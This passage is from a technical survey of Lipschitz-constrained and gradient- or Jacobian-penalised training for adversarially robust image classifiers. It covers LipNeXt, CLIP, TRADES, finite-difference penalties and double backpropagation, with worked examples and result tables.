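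*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Earlier designs computed a computationally intensive function of $\theta$ at every pass through the network. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix $X$ itself and updates it to $X \exp(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a small matrix with $\Delta^\top = -\Delta$, which guarantees that $\exp(\Delta)$ is orthogonal. It approximates $\exp(\Delta)$ by $I + \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2$, which is usually accurate enough because the updates are small, and adds more terms for larger updates. The remaining errors accumulate, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per round of training.

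LipNeXt also does without convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and learns only the orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

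The table lists the certified accuracy of the largest LipNeXt model for each setting. "Generated" means the training data included images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
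| CIFAR-100, generated | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These are the best results in almost every comparison that Hu and colleagues report. The exception is CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 without generated images, where an AOL network reached 49.0%, though its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. On ImageNet, the gain depends on the radius. At radius 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. At 36/255, the best earlier network reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated training images. LipNeXt improved on that by half a percentage point with more than twenty times as many parameters, but without the generated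 images.

### Where certified training stands

The certified radii are still small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 1/255 is invisible, but the change has an L2 size of 55/255, which a certificate at 36/255 does not cover. On ImageNet, the same change measures 1.52, more than the larger of the two radii. Training for a larger radius also lowers clean accuracy. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 1 is 16 points less accurate than the one trained for 36/255.

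More parameters help if there is enough data. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, quadrupling the width of LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not improve it. On the smaller datasets, scaling up the model raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added generated images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, but they doubt this can continue indefinitely. They also know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

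The main advantage of these certificates is that, once $L$ is known, a single run of the network gives both the prediction and its radius. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for large networks, has to run the network on many noisy copies of the input and take a vote, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

The guarantee also depends on the software. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. Power iteration can also cause errors. If it stops early and underestimates the norm of each of 16 layers by 1%, the product is 15% too low and the certified radius 17% too large. Gram iteration, which works on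 the whole matrix instead of a single vector, avoids this problem because it approaches the norm from above. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt. It trains in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, so whether its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 depends on rounding errors throughout training.

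## Training experiments that penalise output differences

A penalty on output differences depends only on how the network behaves on and around real data, whereas Lipschitz margin training uses a bound that holds for every input, including inputs that resemble no image. The penalty works for any architecture because it needs only function values. However, difference quotients give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so they cannot support a certificate.

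### Searching for the steepest pairs

CLIP, short for "Cheap Lipschitz Training", penalises the largest quotient it can find. Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP*, add this term to the average training loss:

$$\lambda \max_{(x,x') \in P} q(x,x'), \qquad q(x,x') = \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

where $P$ is a set of input pairs that changes during training. For each batch, the algorithm

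1. moves both points of every pair towards a larger quotient, replacing $x$ by $x + \tau\, q\, \nabla_x q$ and $x'$ by $x' + \tau\, q\, \nabla_{x'} q$, where $\tau$ sets the step size,
2. updates the weights to lower the batch loss plus $\lambda$ times the largest quotient in $P$.

It also raises $\lambda$ when training accuracy is above a target and lowers it otherwise. The method needs little extra computation because computing the weight update already produces most of what is needed for the gradient with respect to the inputs.

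The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$ from the earlier sections shows how the search works. The pair 0.8 and 1.2 has a quotient of 1.5. With $\tau = 0.01$, the first step moves the points to about 0.74 and 1.14, where the quotient is 1.92. The quotient rises to 2.57 after the second step and reaches 3, the true Lipschitz constant, after the third, because both points then lie on the slope. But if both points start above 1, where the function is flat, the quotient and its gradient are zero, so the pair never moves.

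Bungert and colleagues also analysed an idealised version that penalises the true Lipschitz constant. Increasing $\lambda$ in this version never raises the Lipschitz constant and never lowers the training loss. If the network can fit the data perfectly and the solutions converge as $\lambda$ approaches zero, the limit has the smallest Lipschitz constant of all perfect fits. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the solutions approach a constant function. These results do not cover training with the finite set of pairs used in practice.

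The CLIP tests used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units for handwritten digits and a simple convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The pairs started as 6,000 images held back from training and noisy copies of them. The percentage after each method is its target training accuracy. The PGD attack has an L2 size of 2.

| Training | Digits: unaltered | Digits: noise | Digits: PGD | Clothing: unaltered | Clothing: noise | Clothing: PGD |
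|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 71.8% | 25.3% | 92.0% | 25.7% | 1.9% |
| Weight decay, 90% | 89.7% | 71.9% | 24.8% | 89.6% | 28.1% | 6.0% |
| Weight decay, 85% | 87.2% | 72.3% | 24.9% | 85.4% | 34.2% | 10.2% |
| CLIP, 95% | 90.7% | 70.3% | 24.4% | 91.9% | 19.8% | 9.1% |
| CLIP, 90% | 91.6% | 78.0% | 36.2% | 88.9% | 23.3% | 13.0% |
| CLIP, 85% | 87.2% | 74.5% | 37.7% | 83.1% | 31.9% | 14.9% |

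With a target accuracy of 90%, CLIP raised robust accuracy on the digits by eleven points without lowering clean accuracy. With a target of 95%, it did not help on the digits. The ordinary network reached only 95.6% on its training data, so the algorithm had to keep the penalty close to zero. On the clothing pictures, CLIP made the network more robust to the attack than weight decay did, but less robust to random noise.

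These results are weak evidence about larger networks. The digit classifiers are less accurate than others of similar size, which usually exceed 96%. The attack is also crude. Each step changes every pixel by 0.25, which for 784 pixels is an L2 distance of 7, so it overshoots the permitted radius of 2 and the attack has to pull the image back. A finer search would probably find more adversarial examples. Bungert and colleagues also kept the version of each network that did best against this same attack during training.

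### Why random pairs see little of the slope

Without a search, the estimate depends on how densely the points cover the input space. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) takes the largest quotient over all pairs of data points, or only over pairs within the same batch when the dataset is large. On housing data, this type of estimate gave 1.11 for a linear network whose exact constant was 1.12. Images have too many dimensions to cover densely. Even a grid with two values per pixel would need $2^{784}$ points for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

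Adding random noise to an image is a poor way to find the direction in which the network's output changes fastest. If a function has gradient $g$ and $n$ inputs, its slope in a random direction is typically about $\lVert g \rVert_2/\sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 inputs, this is less than 2% of the steepest slope. A penalty that applies only when the change in output divided by the change in input exceeds a threshold will therefore almost never apply, even if the size of the gradient is well above that threshold.

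Penalising random pairs can still have some effect. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to the training images and penalise quotients above a chosen limit $L$. Their network maps each image to a point in another space and assigns it to the class of the nearest learned prototype. If the prototype classifier tolerates changes of size $r$ in that space and the network's local constant is at most $L$, the whole system tolerates changes of size $r/L$ to the image. Khan and colleagues do not present this radius as a certificate, because they check the limit only on sampled pairs. On handwritten digits, the system kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with $\epsilon = 0.20$, while networks without the penalty failed almost completely. Adversarial training reaches about 96% on the same dataset, even at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

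### TRADES: penalising a change in the prediction

TRADES also searches for a damaging neighbour of each image, but it does not divide by the distance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. The first consists of inputs that the network gets wrong even without an attack. The second consists of inputs that it gets right but that lie within the attack's reach of the decision boundary. TRADES has one loss term for each group:

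$$\mathrm{loss}(x, y) + \beta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big) .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $D$ measures how much two such vectors differ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives $D$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two vectors are equal and grows as they differ more.

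For each image, the algorithm takes several PGD steps to increase $D$ and then updates the weights to lower the whole expression. The search has to start from a slightly perturbed copy of the image, because at the image itself $D$ is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. The second term does not use the correct label, so unlabelled images can contribute to it.

Penalising the change in output discourages different behaviour from penalising the ratio of that change to the distance between inputs. Suppose an output changes by 0.01 over a distance of 0.0001 near one image, and by 0.5 over a distance of 0.5 near another. The ratios are 100 and 1, so CLIP would penalise the first. TRADES would penalise the second far more, and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 would also gain more from the second.

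TRADES also compares probabilities, whereas a Lipschitz penalty usually compares logits. With two classes, if an attack reduces the margin from 20 to 10, the probability of the correct class falls by less than 0.0001, so the TRADES penalty is tiny. If the margin falls from 1 to −1, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27. The first change is five times as large as the second in logits, even though only the second flips the prediction. This may help explain why a TRADES network can be more robust than another network with a smaller measured quotient.

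Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, considered virtual adversarial training, an older method with a penalty much like that of TRADES. This method is equivalent to Lipschitz regularisation with a target constant of zero if $D$ is a true distance and the largest quotient always occurs at the full distance $\epsilon$, because dividing by the distance then only rescales the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not meet the first condition.

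A larger weight $\beta$ makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean inputs. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 27% to 51% and clean accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries, which tested each defence against the best attack programs from a parallel contest. Fooling the TRADES entry required input changes 11% larger on average than fooling the runner-up.

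Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs between 0 and 1 whose class alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that is perfect without an attack fails on every input under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs in both cases. Neighbouring stripes touch, so the example does not meet Yang and colleagues' separation condition, although the common image datasets do.

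### A finite difference in place of a gradient

TRADES needs several gradient steps per image. In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) use only one gradient to choose a direction, then penalise the change in the loss over a short step in that direction. They aim to regularise the input gradient with a penalty proportional to its squared dual norm, $\lVert \nabla_x \mathrm{loss} \rVert_*^2$.

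They justify squaring the norm by changing the attacker's constraint. Instead of limiting the attack to a fixed size, they charge it a cost of $r^2/(2\delta)$ for a change of size $r$. If the curvature of the loss is at most $\kappa$, the attacker's gain is at most

$$r \lVert g \rVert_* + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa r^2 - \frac{r^2}{2\delta},$$

where $g$ is the input gradient. For $\delta\kappa < 1$, the maximum over $r$ is $\frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta\kappa)}\lVert g \rVert_*^2$, so penalising the squared norm limits what the attacker can gain. The argument assumes a twice differentiable loss, but the networks in their main experiments use ReLU.

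For attacks measured in L2, the algorithm works as follows for each image:

1. Compute the input gradient $g$ and set $d = g/\lVert g \rVert_2$, or $d = 0$ if $g = 0$.
2. Treat $d$ as a constant from now on.
3. Compute the loss at $x + hd$, where $h$ is a small fixed distance.
4. Add to the training loss a multiple of

$$\left( \frac{\mathrm{loss}(x + hd) - \mathrm{loss}(x)}{h} \right)^2 .$$

For L∞ attacks, $d$ is the gradient's sign vector divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The quotient then approximates $\lVert g \rVert_1/\sqrt{n}$, and the penalty weight absorbs the constant factor $1/\sqrt{n}$.

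An exact gradient penalty requires double backpropagation, which differentiates the input gradient again with respect to the weights. The finite difference depends on the weights only through two ordinary loss values. If $\Delta$ is the difference between them, its contribution to the weight update is

$$\frac{2\Delta}{h^2}\Big( \nabla_\theta \mathrm{loss}(x+hd) - \nabla_\theta \mathrm{loss}(x) \Big),$$

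which needs only standard backpropagation. Treating $d$ as a constant causes almost no error when $h$ is small. Since $d$ is the direction of steepest increase, a slight rotation of it changes the slope only to second order.

Before Finlay and Oberman, Ororbia and colleagues used this approximation in their method DataGrad, replacing double backpropagation with finite differences. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) describes this earlier work.

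The step size brings in curvature. If $H$ is the Hessian of the loss, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{loss}(x+hd) - \mathrm{loss}(x)}{h} \approx \lVert g \rVert_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} h\, d^\top H d .$$

With $h = 0.01$, a gradient norm of 0.1 and a curvature of 100 along $d$, the quotient is 0.6, so the penalty is 36 times as large as one computed from the exact gradient. Finlay and Oberman expected this to make the loss flatter away from the image as well. But with the same $h$ and gradient norm, a curvature of −20 makes the quotient zero, so the gradient goes unpenalised. Where the gradient is exactly zero, there is no direction to step in and no penalty, however steep the loss becomes farther away.

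Finlay and Oberman set $h$ to 0.01, which is tiny compared with the attacks. In the L∞ version, each value of a CIFAR-10 picture moves by 0.00018, about 170 times less than in an attack of size 8/255. Even so, the networks became flatter over much longer distances. The largest error of the linear approximation within an L2 distance of 0.5 was an estimated 1.80 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.02 in the most strongly regularised one, the same as after adversarial training at 8/255. They did not train a network with an exact gradient penalty for comparison, so the finite step may not be the cause.

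### Results and cost on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks for a 34-layer network, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Finlay and Oberman ran four attacks on 1,000 images and counted an image as robust only if all four failed. One of the four used no gradients, which makes it harder for gradient masking to inflate the results.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack size 2/255 | Attack size 8/255 | Hours |
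|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty gives most of the benefit of adversarial training in about half the time. Finlay and Oberman put the remaining gap in robustness at about five percentage points. For attacks of size 8/255, that figure is correct only in comparison with the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The gap to the network trained at 8/255 is almost 13 points. Adversarial training at 2/255 is also more accurate than the stronger penalty on all three measures, so the reason to use the penalty is its speed.

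Under L2 attacks, the most strongly regularised network had the largest average distance to an adversarial example, 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the better of the adversarially trained networks. This comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarial training used L∞ attacks. As a further check for gradient masking, Finlay and Oberman applied randomised smoothing to the regularised network. Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 37%, compared with 8% for the ordinary network and 43% for one trained specifically for smoothing.

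Finlay and Oberman trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with the L2 version of the penalty in about 33 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.1% to 89.7%, but accuracy under an L∞ attack of size 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 47.2%. Under an attack of size 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy was only 4.1%. The average L2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.55 to 1.75, slightly more than the 1.52 produced by shifting every value by 1/255, a change too small to see. Finlay and Oberman did not have time to run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, so the robustness it would give under the same conditions is unknown.

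### Output differences and gradients on the same network

Finlay and Oberman compared only the speed of finite differences and double backpropagation. Finite differences were about 10% faster on networks for handwritten digits and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. In earlier work on the same 34-layer architecture, Finlay and colleagues penalised the largest gradient norm in each batch, but they also used adversarial training and an extra output layer. Comparing the robustness figures from the two papers therefore can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

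Zhang and colleagues trained the same wide residual network with both kinds of penalty. One of their baselines penalises the input gradient, a defence that Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) had found at least as effective as adversarial training in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Another penalises the difference between the outputs for an image and a randomly perturbed copy. They attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD with an L∞ size of 0.031, or about 8/255.

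| Training | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 95.34% | 0% |
| Output difference, random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At face value, the results show that penalising output differences works much better than penalising gradients, provided the algorithm searches for the perturbed copy. But the network with the gradient penalty matches the 95.29% accuracy of an ordinary network on unaltered pictures. A penalty strong enough to make a network robust usually lowers that accuracy somewhat, so this one was probably too weak to have much effect. Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty reached 41% at almost the same attack size, though on a different network. A fair test would vary the strength of both penalties and compare the networks at equal clean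 accuracy, which none of these papers does. The TRADES result holds under a longer attack, since 1,000 PGD steps lowered accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but more steps of the same attack cannot rule out gradient masking.

Terjék compared the two kinds of penalty on a different task, image generation. In a Wasserstein GAN, one network generates images while another, the critic, learns to tell them from real ones, and the critic's Lipschitz constant should be at most 1. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, enforced this by penalising gradient norms above 1. According to Terjék, they had also tried penalising difference quotients above 1, which worked only on toy problems. Terjék suspected that the choice of pairs was to blame, though another possible explanation is that a quotient covers only the line between two points, while a gradient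 covers every direction around a point. Terjék therefore used a single step of a method like power iteration to search for a steep direction around each image, which takes about as long as computing a gradient penalty.

| Task | Measure of image quality | Quotient penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 12.96 | 15.42 |
| CIFAR-10, batch normalisation in the critic | Inception score (higher is better) | 8.71 | 6.29 |
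| Faces, 1024 by 1024 pixels | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 14.65 | 8.69 |

The quotient penalty did better on the small images and worse on the large images of faces. Terjék notes that other researchers had tuned the face network for the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty in the last two rows also raises the norm towards 1 when it is below 1, so it is not an exact counterpart of the quotient penalty.

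In the first CIFAR-10 comparison, the critic's sampled gradient norms settled at about 5 under both penalties. But the search found many more pairs with a quotient above 1 in the critic trained with the gradient penalty, so the two critics differed in sensitivity around the sampled points despite having similar gradient norms at them. This check favoured the quotient penalty, because its critic was trained against the same search.

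## Training experiments that penalise the Jacobian

Penalising derivatives avoids the need to search for a pair of inputs between which the network's output changes steeply. However, it makes each training step more complicated, because updating the weights requires the derivative of a derivative.

### Double backpropagation

Penalising the Jacobian predates the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) added a Jacobian-dependent term to the usual training loss, so that small changes to a picture of a character would change the output less. They called the method double backpropagation and aimed to improve accuracy on new characters.

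Ross and Doshi-Velez, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the same method as a defence. Their training loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(x, y) + \lambda \lVert g \rVert_2^2, \qquad g = \nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(x,y).$$

One training step works as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient $g$ and records every operation it performs.
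3. The algorithm squares and adds up the entries of $g$, multiplies the sum by $\lambda$ and adds the result to the loss.
4. Another backward pass differentiates this total with respect to the weights $\theta$, going back through the operations of both earlier passes.

The last step needs the derivative of the penalty,

$$\nabla_\theta \lVert g \rVert_2^2 = 2 \sum_i g_i\, \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \theta},$$

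where each $\partial g_i/\partial\theta$ is a mixed second derivative of the loss, once by the input and once by the weights. Take a network with a single weight, $f(x) = wx$, and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx-y)^2$. With $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $w = 2$, the input gradient is $w(wx-y) = 2$, so the penalty is 4 before multiplication by $\lambda$. The derivative of the input gradient with respect to $w$ is $2wx - y = 3$, so the derivative of the penalty is $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 12$.

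In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, the penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM roughly tripled it. The recorded operations also take up memory, and some software libraries didn't support second derivatives for every operation. Finlay and Oberman avoid second derivatives by using a finite difference.

A further problem with ReLU networks is that the penalty gives the biases no gradient, although they help to determine where the kinks lie. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) derives the gradient of a Jacobian penalty in fully connected networks. The part that reaches the biases depends on the second derivative of the activation function, which is zero for ReLU except at the kink. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$ is flat at $x = 1.2$, so the penalty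 and its gradient for every weight and bias are zero there, even though the slope is 3 just over 0.2 away.

### Four quantities to penalise

Papers on the subject penalise several different quantities under similar names. Suppose a network with two inputs and two classes has the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

at some input, and gives the correct class, the one in the top row, a probability of 0.9. Writing $J_k$ for row $k$ and $K$ for the number of classes, the penalties are:

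| Penalty | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $\lVert \nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss} \rVert_2^2$ | 0.04 |
| Frobenius norm | $\lVert J \rVert_F^2 = \sum_k \lVert J_k \rVert_2^2$ | 20 |
| Spectral norm | $\lVert J \rVert_2^2$ | 18 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | $\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{l,m} \lVert J_l - J_m \rVert_2^2$ | 2 |

The values differ so much because most of this Jacobian has no effect on the predicted class. Increasing the input's first coordinate raises both logits equally, so only the second coordinate changes the difference between them, by 2 per unit. The Frobenius and spectral norms count both coordinates, while the other two penalties count only the second. The input gradient is also multiplied by one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct class, here 0.1, so this penalty hardly acts on inputs that the network classifies correctly and with confidence.

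The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values, and the squared spectral norm is the largest of those squares. In the example they are 18 and 2. The Frobenius norm is therefore at least as large as the spectral norm, and at most $\sqrt{K}$ times as large, because a Jacobian with $K$ rows has at most $K$ nonzero singular values. The ratio is largest when all the singular values are equal. With ten singular values of 1, the Frobenius norm is 3.16, but the Jacobian does not lengthen any input change. A Jacobian with a single nonzero singular value of 3.16 gets the same Frobenius penalty but is over three times as sensitive in its worst direction. A spectral penalty would distinguish the two, but it requires a search for the worst direction at every input.

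Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, justify the Frobenius penalty with an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. To first order, this distance is at least

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert J(x) \rVert_F}.$$

The expression resembles the margin certificate, but it uses the Jacobian at a single input instead of a bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it guarantees nothing about a nonlinear network. In the example, where the margin is 1, the expression gives 0.16, while the linear approximation's boundary is 0.5 away. Most of the difference comes from the part of the Jacobian that moves both logits together.

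Hein and Andriushchenko designed the cross-Lipschitz penalty to ignore the part of the Jacobian that all logits share. The penalty shrinks the gradients of the differences between logits at the training inputs, because such gradients appear in the denominator of their local robustness guarantee. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the penalty nor the cross-entropy loss.

The difference between the cross-Lipschitz and Frobenius penalties is smaller than it looks. If $\bar J$ is the average of the Jacobian's rows, then

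$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{l,m} \lVert J_l - J_m \rVert_2^2 = \frac{2}{K} \sum_k \lVert J_k - \bar J \rVert_2^2 .$$

The cross-Lipschitz penalty is therefore $2/K$ times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after its average row is subtracted from every row. If a network ends in a linear layer, subtracting the average row of that layer's weights from every row has the same effect on the Jacobian. This leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged and makes the squared Frobenius norm exactly $K/2$ times the cross-Lipschitz penalty. If nothing else penalises the weights, the two methods therefore have the same best solution once $\lambda$ is adjusted for this factor. Jakubovitz and Giryes reported that cross-Lipschitz regularisation was too slow for 100 classes because it needs $K(K-1)/2$ differences, but with this identity the penalty can be computed from only $K$ gradients.

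A network can also lower the Frobenius penalty by shrinking all its logits, which does not move the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss limits this because it decreases as the margins grow. A drop in the Jacobian's norm shows greater robustness only if the margins have shrunk proportionally less.

### Estimating the norm with one random vector

Computing the Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues use a single pass instead. They draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with one entry per class, compute the gradient of the single number $v \cdot z$ with respect to the input, and multiply the gradient's squared length by $K$.

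The result is correct on average. The gradient of $v \cdot z$ is $vJ$, a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, and its squared length is

$$\lVert vJ \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i,j} v_i v_j \,(J_i \cdot J_j).$$

All directions of $v$ are equally likely, so flipping the sign of one entry makes no difference to the probabilities. The average of $v_i v_j$ is therefore zero whenever $i \ne j$. The squares of the $K$ entries always add up to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so the average of each $v_i^2$ is $1/K$. This leaves

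$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert vJ \rVert_2^2 = \frac{1}{K} \sum_i \lVert J_i \rVert_2^2 = \frac{1}{K}\lVert J \rVert_F^2 .$$

For the matrix above, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $vJ = (4.24, 0)$, with squared length 18, so the estimate is 36. With $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, $vJ = (0, 1.41)$, with squared length 2, so the estimate is 4. The average of 36 and 4 is 20, the true value. Over all directions, the estimate varies between these two values with a standard deviation of 11.3.

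Hoffman and colleagues proved that the variance of one estimate is at most $2(K-1)/(K+2)$ times the square of the true value. With ten classes, the standard deviation can be up to 1.22 times the true value, so a single estimate may be far off. Training averages the penalty over a batch, with a new random vector for each image. For 100 images with similar norms, the standard deviation of the average is at most about 12% of the true value. In tests on handwritten digits, training with one random vector per image gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as using the exact penalty.

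The estimate increased training time by a factor of about 1.3 for the digit network and about 2 for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* had used the same projection two years earlier and found no loss of accuracy compared with the full Frobenius penalty. In those tests, penalising the Jacobian of the logits also worked somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities. Hoffman and colleagues added the bound on the error and the tests against attacks.

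### The first robustness tests

The early experiments used small networks and attacks that are weak by current standards. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a network with two convolutional layers on handwritten digits, greyscale house numbers, and notMNIST, a set of letters in different fonts. They chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best accuracy against FGSM examples made for other networks, while keeping clean accuracy above 97% of its usual value.

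They attacked every network with FGSM examples made for that network and with examples made for the others. Against examples made for other networks, the gradient penalty was about as effective as adversarial training. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to an L∞ size of 0.3, the size it had trained on, and the penalty was generally better for larger ones. But the penalised network seemed vulnerable to examples made for it, and these also fooled all the other networks. On house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the highest accuracy both against examples made for the network itself and against those made for ordinary networks.

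Ross and Doshi-Velez used two other attacks. They ran a targeted version of FGSM, which steps towards a chosen wrong class, with both one step and many. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes one or two pixels at a time, picking those that most raise the probability of the chosen class. Applied to the penalised network, these attacks often produced pictures that looked like the wrong class. Eleven people judged such pictures in a study. For the digits, they considered the attack's target the most plausible label for 16.4% of the pictures made with the penalised network and 2.0% of those made with the ordinary one. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. They also found fewer of the penalised network's errors unreasonable, but with so few participants these differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level ($p = 0.07$ for digits and 0.08 for house numbers).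 The study did not include adversarially trained networks.

Hein and Andriushchenko observed something similar with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. For one picture of a 1, their attack needed a change of L2 size 2.6 before the penalised network classified it as an 8, and the altered picture looked like something between the two digits. With weight decay, a change of 1.2 was enough, and the picture was still clearly a 1. These networks had a single hidden layer. On digits, the penalty improved both the distance to adversarial examples and the guaranteed radius, but results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.

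Hein and Andriushchenko also tested kernel classifiers, which score an image by its similarity to the training images. On digits, the cross-Lipschitz penalty raised the average distance to an adversarial example from 1.91 with the standard penalty to 3.12, and lowered the test error from 1.48% to 1.44%. But the guaranteed radius fell from 0.058 to 0.045. They suspected that their bound for kernel classifiers was too loose, so the smaller radius may not reflect a real loss of robustness.

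Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the Frobenius penalty in a second training phase, after the network had already reached high accuracy, so the method can also be used to improve an existing network. On digits, starting the penalty later gave slightly higher clean accuracy than penalising from the beginning (98.44% against 98.35%) and slightly more robustness. They measured robustness with DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation until the network's answer changes. The table gives the average L2 size of the change to the image as a percentage of the image's L2 norm.

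| Training | Digits: clean | Digits: distance | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% | 59.64% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial training | 99.03% | 22.38% | 88.88% | 1.23% | 60.67% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% | 62.55% | 0.76% |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% | – | – |
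| Jacobian penalty | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% | 59.20% | 1.55% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00% | 36.29% | 88.49% | 6.03% | 60.38% | 3.34% |

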